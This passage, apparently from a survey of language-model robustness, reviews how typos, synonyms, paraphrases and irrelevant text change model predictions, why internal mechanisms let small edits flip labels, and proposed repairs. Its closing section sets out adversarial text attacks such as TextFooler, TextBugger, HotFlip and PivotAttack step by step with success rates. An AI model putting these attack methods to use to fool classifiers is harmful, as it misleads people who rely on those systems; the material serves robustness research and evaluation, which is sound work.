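For sentiment labels, a tester can skip the similarities and compare counts. Suppose a model calls the original tweet positive in nine of ten runs and the perturbed tweet positive in five of ten. If the 20 labels were split at random into two groups of ten, about 14% of splits would be at least as uneven, so the result is weak evidence that the perturbation changed the prediction. With 27 of 30 runs against 15 of 30, the figure falls to about 0.2%. Ten runs per tweet can therefore miss a real fall from 90%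 to 50%, so a non-significant result does not show that the prediction is stable.

Statistical significance also depends on how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about care, running each prompt ten times. On one question, swapping the patient's gender changed the two models' answers by nearly the same amount. Only the larger model's change was significant, because its repeated answers to the same prompt varied less than half as much as the smaller model's. A p-value is therefore of little use for judging robustness unless the tester also reports the size of the change.

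Yang and colleagues argue that testers who attribute a change to a particular edit must also compare its effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase. In a separate test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions when the patient's gender changed. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. In the Llama tests, changes were larger than the variation between runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 they were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

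The flip rate also depends on how many words the paraphrase changes. As the share of a description's tokens that were altered rose from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Flip rates under paraphrase can therefore differ between two studies mainly because one paraphrased more heavily.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured instability that average accuracy conceals. They put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before each benchmark question. The pseudo-words were random strings of three to eight letters, so they contained no information about the answer. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different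 pseudo-word texts.

Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and sᵢⱼ the probability with text j. With M texts and N questions, the change for one question and the instability of the model are:

Δᵢ = (1 / M) × Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

instability = (1 / N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-affected questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by averaging Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest values and reversing the sign.

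Suppose a test has ten questions. Added text lowers the model's chance of a correct answer from 90% to 30% on one question, raises it from 40% to 80% on a second and from 50% to 70% on a third, and leaves the other seven unchanged. The average change is (−60 + 40 + 20) / 10 = 0, so overall accuracy doesn't change. Instability is (60 + 40 + 20) / 10 = 12%, and worst-tail degradation, measured here on a single question, is 60%.

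Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. The formula takes absolute values, which makes random differences between runs positive, and the worst 10% will include questions on which the model did worse only by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by simulating an experiment in which nothing changes. They draw both the "before" and the "after" answers from the 20 runs without added text, compute the two measures, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then subtract the averages from the observed values.

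The correction is large for stable models. GPT-5.5's raw instability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 4.6%, of which 2.2 percentage points were noise. Across the four benchmarks, noise made up about half to two thirds of GPT-5.5's raw figure. For Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro, it made up less than a fifth.

Subtraction can remove too much. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b has a corrected instability of 1.2% and an average change of −2.1 points, although an average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average change. To check the tail losses, Zhang and colleagues used half the runs to choose the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the losses on them. These losses were higher than the corrected figures in 31 of 32 cases, so the corrected figures are probably not exaggerated.

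The table gives the corrected results for two benchmarks, in percentage points. The models answered without reasoning first, or with the least reasoning their settings allowed.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss | GPQA: average change | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
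| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Mistral Large 3 lost only three points of average accuracy on GPQA, but it lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 did better, with instability of at most 4.9% and a tail loss of at most 12.2% on any of the four benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability in the study, 13.6% on GPQA, but it is a poor example of cancellation because the nonsense text mostly helped the model, raising its average accuracy by 8.5 points.

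The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise cannot explain this, since the changes in two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73. The questions therefore do not seem to be inherently fragile, and a tester cannot find one model's weak points by testing another. A question's ambiguity did not predict the changes either. The model's own uncertainty predicted them slightly, as questions that it answered correctly only some of the time tended to change more, but in either direction.

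Adding 10,000 tokens to a question is not a small change, but Zhang and colleagues also found measurable instability with only ten tokens of pseudo-words, and with ordinary web pages or earlier questions and answers in place of nonsense. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, reports similar cancellation for a much smaller edit. Swapping commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed about fifty answers on each model but barely changed average accuracy. Tran's tests on ARC-Challenge ranked the options by probability, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise, but the options stayed the same, so a mismatch in answer format is a less likely explanation.

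Reasoning before answering reduced the effect of the pseudo-words but did not remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its tail loss from 19.7% to 6.4%. On SimpleQA, where the model must recall a fact, the tail loss fell less, from 11.8% to 7.6%. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning gave most of the benefit. Raising the level from medium to high did not reduce the tail loss for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

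### Checking that the meaning survives

A tester who uses synonyms or paraphrases has to check whether they changed the question, which isn't necessary with pseudo-words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may not always keep the meaning. In a patient's description, a small change of wording can shift the emphasis or make another diagnosis plausible.

A common check is to ask a language model whether the original and edited texts mean the same thing. Tran does this for a library of 68 perturbations and also measures how many characters changed, because a judge could score well by approving texts that are almost identical. As a negative control, Tran includes edits that do change the content. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 15% of these and 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. It accepted all the changes to layout and padding, but only 74% of word-level changes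 such as typos and synonyms.

The tests used only six source texts, so these rates are not reliable estimates for each kind of edit. The judge also made at least one obvious mistake, approving a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a different check, based on answers instead of meaning. For each of 26 models and each question in a statistics test, it compares 30 answers to the original prompt with 30 to the perturbed prompt. The differences in the number of correct answers centred near zero, which suggests that the perturbations did not systematically give away or obscure the answer. But a mixture of helpful and misleading perturbations would produce the same result, because their effects would cancel out, as flips can in average accuracy. The paper acknowledges that the check does not prove each perturbation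 neutral.

The most direct way to check whether an edit changed the correct label is to have people label the edited text blind, as in *FLUKE*. A changed prediction then counts against the model only if those people still choose the original label. Blind labelling is expensive, but sentiment tests need it more than most because swapping words such as "thoughtful" and "polite" may change the sentiment.

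### Does stability follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that instability mainly reflects the difficulty of the task. In their view, a model that has mastered a task will answer consistently however the question is worded, so robustness needs less separate attention. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two temperatures. An example counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Differences in accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

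In one of the datasets, IMDB, the models classified film reviews by sentiment. This task is easy, and accuracy was between 95% and 97%, but between 6% and 19% of the reviews received more than one answer. Some of that variation probably comes from random sampling, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each configuration once at temperatures above zero.

The models were far more consistent than chance would predict. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently in each configuration, it would get all 24 right on only 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of reviews. But this baseline is easy to beat, because some reviews are harder than others, and errors will cluster on those reviews even if the model is quite sensitive to wording.

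Several results suggest that accuracy is not the whole explanation:

- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had nearly equal accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.
- In a separate benchmark of questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness score, because that score also rewards models that are consistently wrong.
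- In the pseudo-word tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were within a point of each other on MMLU-Pro, yet GPT-5.4's tail loss was more than twice as large.

Training can also raise accuracy and instability together. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but worst-tail loss under irrelevant text rose from 24.5% to 40.7%. By contrast, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open-weight models and found that supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of the same training, reduced sensitivity, as did larger size. That study measured sensitivity inside the model, as changes in how groups of input words jointly affect the output. These changes can be large even when the answer stays the same. The two studies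 used different perturbations and measures, so they do not settle whether such training makes answers more stable.

High accuracy is thus a reasonable sign that ordinary variations in wording will do little harm, at least for open-weight models. It is a less reliable sign that a model will withstand someone searching for wording that makes it fail. For example, FinBERT's accuracy was very high before the paraphrase attack and fell sharply under it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test attacks and say that their conclusions may not apply to them.

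### Comparison with people

People can also respond to changes in wording. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for two tasks: rating how offensive a text is and identifying an emotion. Li and colleagues kept the texts the same and measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the original instructions, on a scale where 0 means no change.

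The average movement was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models, but this does not show that people were less stable. Each text had ten human answers per version of the instructions and 100 answers from each model, and two groups of ten people will differ noticeably even when they read identical instructions. Different people answered each version, so the study could not measure whether any individual's answer changed.

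Li and colleagues put more weight on how much the movement varied from one change to another. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, which suggests that the wording of the instructions mattered less to people. The small human samples weaken this comparison too, because chance variation can mask real differences between versions.

Li and colleagues conclude that typos and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. The typos were in the instructions and labels, so the result does not directly apply to misspelled tweets or reviews. People's answers still changed significantly in one of the two versions with misspelled labels that they saw, and when the labels were reversed in the offensiveness task. Replacing the labels with others, such as a seven-point scale in place of five phrases, strongly affected both people and models. A model's answers may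 shift after such a replacement because the question itself has changed.

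## Why can a small change of wording change the answer?

Even a one-letter change to a text alters the numbers a language model computes from it. The predicted label changes when this alteration is larger than the gap between the model's scores for its first and second choices. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why harmless edits sometimes have large effects. Testing them requires access to a model's internal values, so the evidence comes from open-weight models. The three main explanations rest on experiments with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Experiments on models of about 30 billion parameters support parts of two of them, but none of these studies examined the internals of the leading commercial models.

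### From a typo to a different label

Suppose a customer tweets that a bookcase was an "easy assembly" but types "asssembly". Before the model processes the tweet, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but "asssembly" can become "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is rare. *TokSuite* (2025) finds that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

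The model next looks up a vector for each token, so two unfamiliar vectors replace the one for "assembly". In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, using weights that it computes from the vectors. The typo therefore also affects how much the other words contribute. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes out how a changed vector enters these weights. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines a score for each label.

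The disturbance does not necessarily grow as it passes through the model's layers. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons in the middle layers that help to recover a misspelled word from its wider context. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) isolates the effect of how text is split into tokens by keeping the spelling correct and cutting the text into single characters. Models trained only to predict text could not continue it coherently, but they could after supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of assistant training. An unusual split alone is therefore a weak explanation for a changed answer in an assistant model. A typo also removes or changes letters, so the model has to infer the intended word.

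Training a model on randomly varied token splits tests the tokenizer's role more directly. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), this training raised a very small model's accuracy on questions with keyboard errors from 29% to 41%, while its accuracy over all question types fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. The gain may be only five questions, since 29% and 41% match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41.

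Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared the effects of typos and synonyms inside models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2, typos in 5% of characters raised the average prediction error per token from 3.9 to 5.9, while synonyms for 5% of words raised it only to 4.2. But when 5% of characters are typos, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing one, so the misspelled texts had many more altered words than the texts with synonyms. Typos also complicate layer-by-layer comparisons because they can change the number of tokens, after which the same position in the two texts no longer holds the same word.

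### Margin and sensitivity

The margin m(x) is the gap between the scores of the two leading labels, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let d be the distance that a perturbation moves the model's internal vector, and s the sensitivity, meaning the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. A flip is possible only if

m(x) ≤ s × d

A tweet with probabilities of 0.95 for positive, 0.04 for neutral and 0.01 for negative has a margin of ln(0.95 / 0.04) = 3.17. A second tweet, with 0.48 for positive and 0.42 for neutral, has a margin of 0.13. If a typo moves the vector by 2 units and the sensitivity is 0.5, the margin can change by at most 1. The first tweet then keeps its label with a margin of at least 2.17, and a typo would have to move its vector by more than 6.3 units to flip it. The second tweet's label may flip, but not if the vector moves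 in a direction that leaves the margin unchanged or widens it.

The same inequality can certify a prediction if s has a proven upper limit. The studies below instead estimate sensitivity, usually from the gradient, which gives how fast an output changes when the vector moves very slightly.

### How far the internal vector moves

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near the original input. If h₀ and h₁ are a layer's vectors for two wordings of a prompt, and y is the correct answer, then approximately

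|log Pr(y | h₁) − log Pr(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance and the gradient, in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between two wordings grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread apart inputs with the same meaning, so the outputs can differ widely.

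The contrast is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and it could grow just because the vectors get longer from layer to layer. Also, a high upper limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one.

To test for a causal effect, Liu and Chu replaced the internal vector for one wording with the vector for another and let the model finish its computation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer differed between wordings by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 when they replaced it halfway through, and to 0.73 when they replaced it three quarters of the way through. The effect of the wording therefore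 passes through these vectors. But copying a vector from one computation into another is almost certain to make their results more alike, so the experiment is little help in explaining why the vectors separated.

In most cases typos moved the vector furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenization, since a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. *Brittlebench* similarly found that typos usually reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

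Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether such quantities predict flips in larger models. They took 500 MMLU questions, each with six rewrites, and for each model kept the questions it answered correctly in the original wording. Qwen3-32B then failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites, and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

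For Qwen3-32B, a straight-line forecast from the middle layer scored only 0.683, and it almost never predicted a change large enough to cross the margin. The margin alone scored 0.869. A formula combining the margin, the distance moved and the growth of that distance between two later layers scored 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma. This supports margin and movement as causes of flips but counts against the straight-line approximation that Liu and Chu rely on. The 0.953 may be slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues chose the two layers using the same questions they scored the formula on.

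Whether a rewording changes the answer depends on the direction in which it shifts the model's internal state, as well as on the size of the shift. On new reading questions, Hu and colleagues shifted the output of one attention component in Qwen3-32B back towards its value for the original wording. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while shifts of the same size in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. The harmful direction also depended on the context. In another test, which used four orders of the answer options, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused failures did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. The failures therefore can't be attributed to the wording alone, and a tester who tries only one order of options will miss many of them.

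### How much movement the last step tolerates

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider only the final step, in which the model turns its last vector into probabilities. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far that vector can move before the list of probabilities changes by more than a chosen amount ε:

δ = ε / √( Σᵢ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is the vector the model uses to score that token, and μ is the average of these vectors weighted by probability. If there are only two possible labels, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their vectors are a distance D apart, the formula reduces to δ = ε / (√2 × p(1 − p) × D). The bound is then about five times as large for a tweet with p = 0.95 as for one with p = 0.53.

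The bound limits how much the probabilities can change, but the label can still flip. At a probability of exactly 0.5, the slightest change can flip the label, even though δ is still above zero. The experiments set ε to 1, which allows a fall from 0.95 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues use the bound to compare prompts, so the exact value of ε matters little for their purpose, but δ is not a distance within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

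In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, δ tended to rise with the margin on 360 prompts where the model was confident, with a correlation of 0.62. On 309 more varied prompts the correlation was −0.40, and δ was largest when the model spread its probability over many tokens. No single probability can change much then, but a small change can easily alter which token is most likely. The bound is therefore useful for predicting flips mainly when the model is confident.

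Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise both δ and accuracy. On ambiguous MMLU questions, in results they call illustrative, worst-case accuracy under perturbation rose from 15% to 30%. Since accuracy was also a target, the higher δ may not have caused the improvement. Raising δ can make an error more stable. For one arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" increased δ from 8.2 to 47.0 and cut accuracy from 100% to 0%.

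### A shift in one direction

If typos moved a model's scores at random, their effects would average out over many typos. Zhou and colleagues found that they often do not. For many internal values M, the average over perturbed versions of an input differs from the value for the original. The perturbation then has a systematic part, which pushes the scores one way, and a random part. Zhou and colleagues try to remove the first by subtracting an estimate of it:

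M\*(x) = M(x) − b(x)

Suppose typos lower the margin of "positive" over "neutral" by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A positive tweet with a margin of 0.3 will then flip to neutral under about 69% of typos. Adding 0.4 to the margin reduces this to about 7%, but it would also relabel a correctly spelled neutral tweet as positive if "neutral" led by only 0.3.

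A correction that varies with the input can avoid some of this damage. Zhou and colleagues used linear regression to fit such a correction to pairs of original and perturbed prompts. Their method needs access to the model's weights but no correct labels. The table gives average results for classification tasks on which the model had a balanced accuracy of at least 70% and lost more than 1% to perturbations. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, and losses are percentages of the original balanced accuracy.

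| Perturbation | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Change on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen-3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

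Qwen's recovery under format changes is strong evidence that much of the damage in that case was systematic. The explanation fits Llama less well. Its 20.1% average has a standard deviation of 96.6 percentage points across tasks, so the correction evidently made some tasks worse. For typos and similar text changes, the correction reduced Llama's and Olmo's accuracy on original prompts so much that it would help overall only if perturbed prompts were common. All three models were base models, so they lacked the assistant training that, in *Broken Tokens?*, made models more tolerant of unusual splits.

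*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found a related shift in larger models. With the nouns removed from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen3.8-27B gave 90% of the items the same answer. Recentring its answer scores recovered up to 10 points of accuracy. Removing nouns changes the meaning, so this result does not show that typos or synonyms cause the same shift in a model of that size.

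### Repairs as tests of the explanations

If an explanation is right, removing the supposed cause should make answers more stable. Researchers measure the benefit as an average over many inputs, so a successful repair does not guarantee that any particular tweet will keep its label. Zhou and colleagues derive guarantees for their correction, but these only limit the share of random perturbations on which it fails.

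The simplest fix is to undo the perturbation before the model acts on it. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) had a model correct a perturbed instruction, such as one asking it to "clahsify" a text, and then follow the corrected version, a method they call self-denoising. They tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, and perturbed only the instructions. Performance drop is the share of the original accuracy lost to the perturbation.

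| Method | Drop with character edits | Drop with word replacements | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated, with a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |
| Aligning internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

One round of self-denoising removed about four fifths of the damage from character edits but only a quarter of that from word replacements. This fits the tokenization account, since correcting the spelling restores the original tokens. A replaced word is harder to detect because it is correctly spelled. Some replacements also changed the instruction's meaning, as when "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion".

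Vector alignment tests Liu and Chu's account more directly. Agrawal and colleagues trained the model to give edited and original instructions similar vectors in its middle layer. This reduced the damage from each kind of edit by about a third, so the distance between the vectors matters, but reducing it at one layer leaves most of the damage.

Step-by-step reasoning also makes answers more stable, but its theoretical explanation is doubtful. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how much an input change of size ‖δ‖ can alter the model's state after K reasoning steps:

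change ≤ (Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

Here γ, which they assume is below 1, limits how much of a perturbation one step passes to the next. C limits how much the input adds at each step, and A is the largest relative change after the first step. They conclude that longer reasoning dampens a perturbation without removing it. But the limit falls with K only if A is larger than C / (1 − γ), and by their definitions A cannot exceed C, so the limit rises with K. Their experiments, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, did find more consistent answers with more steps, but the theorem does not explain this result.

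Another approach is to train the model on many wordings of each task. The thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that different wordings can produce conflicting changes to the model's parameters during training. In Llama 3.2-1B, at least two wordings produced opposite changes for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their size. For each parameter, Sadrieh's method finds whether the increases or the decreases have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

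Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, the remedy roughly halved the variation in scores between wordings of the same example. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which were already more stable. Sadrieh trained only small matrices added to those larger models, instead of changing all their parameters, so size may not be the reason the advantage disappeared.

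The thesis also shows that a uniform correction has limits, because how well a wording works depends partly on the example. Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst wording of a whole dataset with the average gap for single examples, and found that 54% of the single-example gap depended on the pairing of wording and example. The share ranged from 15% on one dataset to more than 70% on others. The remedy also rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples, and the 1-billion-parameter model gave the same answer under every wording in four of them, including one where that answer was wrong.

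## Why does surviving an attack not guarantee a stable prediction?

An attack that fails to flip a prediction shows only that the prediction held on the versions of the text it tried, whereas a single flip proves that the prediction is unstable. Most attacks try a few hundred or a few thousand versions, but a text may have millions, or far more. The number of flips an attack finds also depends on settings the tester chooses, so the same model can look fragile in one paper and robust in another.

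### How an attack searches

Most attacks on text classifiers follow the same steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by how much each one influences the prediction.
2. Take the most influential word and list its permitted replacements, which may be synonyms or misspellings.
3. Discard any replacement that changes the meaning too much, according to an automatic similarity check.
4. Run the model on each remaining version. If the label changes, stop and report a success. If not, keep the replacement that does most damage to the correct label and move on to the next word.
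5. Give up when no words are left or when the attack reaches its limit on queries, a query being one run of the model on one version.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, is the standard example for synonyms. It measures a word's influence by deleting it:

influence(w) = Pr(y | x) − Pr(y | x without w)

If a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.60 once "contrived" is deleted, the influence of "contrived" is 0.30. If the deletion changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler then considers up to 50 replacement words whose vectors are close to the original word's, keeps those with the same part of speech, and compares the old and new sentences using a separate program that turns sentences into vectors. In one successful attack, it changed "contrived situations" to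 "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" in a reviewer's complaint about characters estranged from reality. The classifier changed its label, though the complaint means the same thing.

Misspelling attacks work in a similar way. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, which ranks words using only the model's outputs and then misspells the highest-ranked ones, such as changing "Artist" to "Artsit". Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary, so a misspelled word became an unknown word. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a more thorough search that tries five edits on each important word (inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and substituting a related word) and keeps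 the most damaging. In long texts, it starts with the sentences that most strongly support the current label.

These three attacks can work from the model's outputs. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), needs its parameters as well, because it uses the gradient of the loss J, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b at a given position is

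change in J ≈ ∂J/∂b − ∂J/∂a

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible single-character change, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model on each one. In a news story about Soweto marking its centenary "in a mood of optimism", changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's label from world news to science and technology, and the model had 95% confidence in the new label.

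At the other extreme, an attacker may see only the label, and so can't tell whether replacing a word has brought the text closer to a different label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) masks words at random to look for a small group of words that keeps the label the same as long as the group is unchanged. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the group is "great" and "character". The attack then replaces those words. The paper tests it on small classifiers and on two recent families of language models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

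### What the success rate depends on

New attacks often change both the search method and the permitted replacements, which makes it hard to tell which change raised the success rate. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by running several search methods over identical sets of replacements, with no limit on queries. The table gives results for 500 film-review sentences and BERT, a language model from 2018 that is far smaller than current ones. Each entry is the attack success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

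| Search method | Neighbouring word vectors | HowNet dictionary | WordNet dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy search | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

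Greedy search tests every replacement of every word at each step and keeps the best one. Beam search keeps the best eight partly altered texts instead of one, and particle swarm optimisation repeatedly alters and recombines 60 texts. With the HowNet replacements, an attack that ranked words by deletion failed on 46% of the sentences, while particle swarm failed on 18% with the same model and the same rules.

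The source of the replacement words affected attack success even more. Attacks that ranked words by deletion succeeded three times as often with replacements from either dictionary as with replacements from word vectors, partly because the attacks in the three columns also use different similarity checks.

Ranking the words hardly helped in this test, where Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had altered every word it could. Ranking probably matters most when an attack has to succeed with few changes. In an earlier test, Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, and BERT classified 68.3% of film-review sentences correctly when TextFooler changed words in random order, compared with 11.5% when it ranked them.

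The query limit also affects whether an attack succeeds. On the longer Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking by deletion, using WordNet, succeeded on 54.3% of texts with an average of 238 queries. Particle swarm succeeded on 74.9% but needed 28,971 queries. Ranking methods do better under a small limit, but greedy and beam search overtake them as the limit grows. The attack in *BufferSearch* (2023) found several times as many flips as TextFooler when queries were scarce, and *LBA* (2026) describes a label-only attack that kept improving as its query limit rose.

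Recent papers, among them *OASIS* (2026), therefore compare attacks at a fixed number of queries. This makes the comparison fair, but it can make the model look more robust than it is. Liang and colleagues' main comparison allowed 100 queries per text. TextFooler, which also has access to the model's probabilities, averaged 1,134 queries per full-length film review when attacking BERT.

The similarity threshold can affect an attack's success rate more than either the search or the limit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to judge TextFooler's output and found that it often changed the meaning. In one review, "surprisingly romantic ride" became "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They then kept TextFooler's search but required replacement words and whole sentences to be much closer to the originals, and added a grammar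 checker. The success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film-review sentences, from 85.0% to 13.9% on full film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the drop. Removing it raised the rate on film-review sentences to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

Neither 86.6% nor 10.6% is fully accurate, because the looser rules behind the first figure count some changes of meaning as model errors, and the stricter rules behind the second throw out some real errors. People who read TextFooler's altered film reviews were on average unsure whether the meaning had survived. But in Jin and colleagues' own study, which used a different classifier, people's sentiment labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time. Agreement on the label is the test that matters for sentiment classification,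 and a sentence can keep its sentiment while losing some of its meaning.

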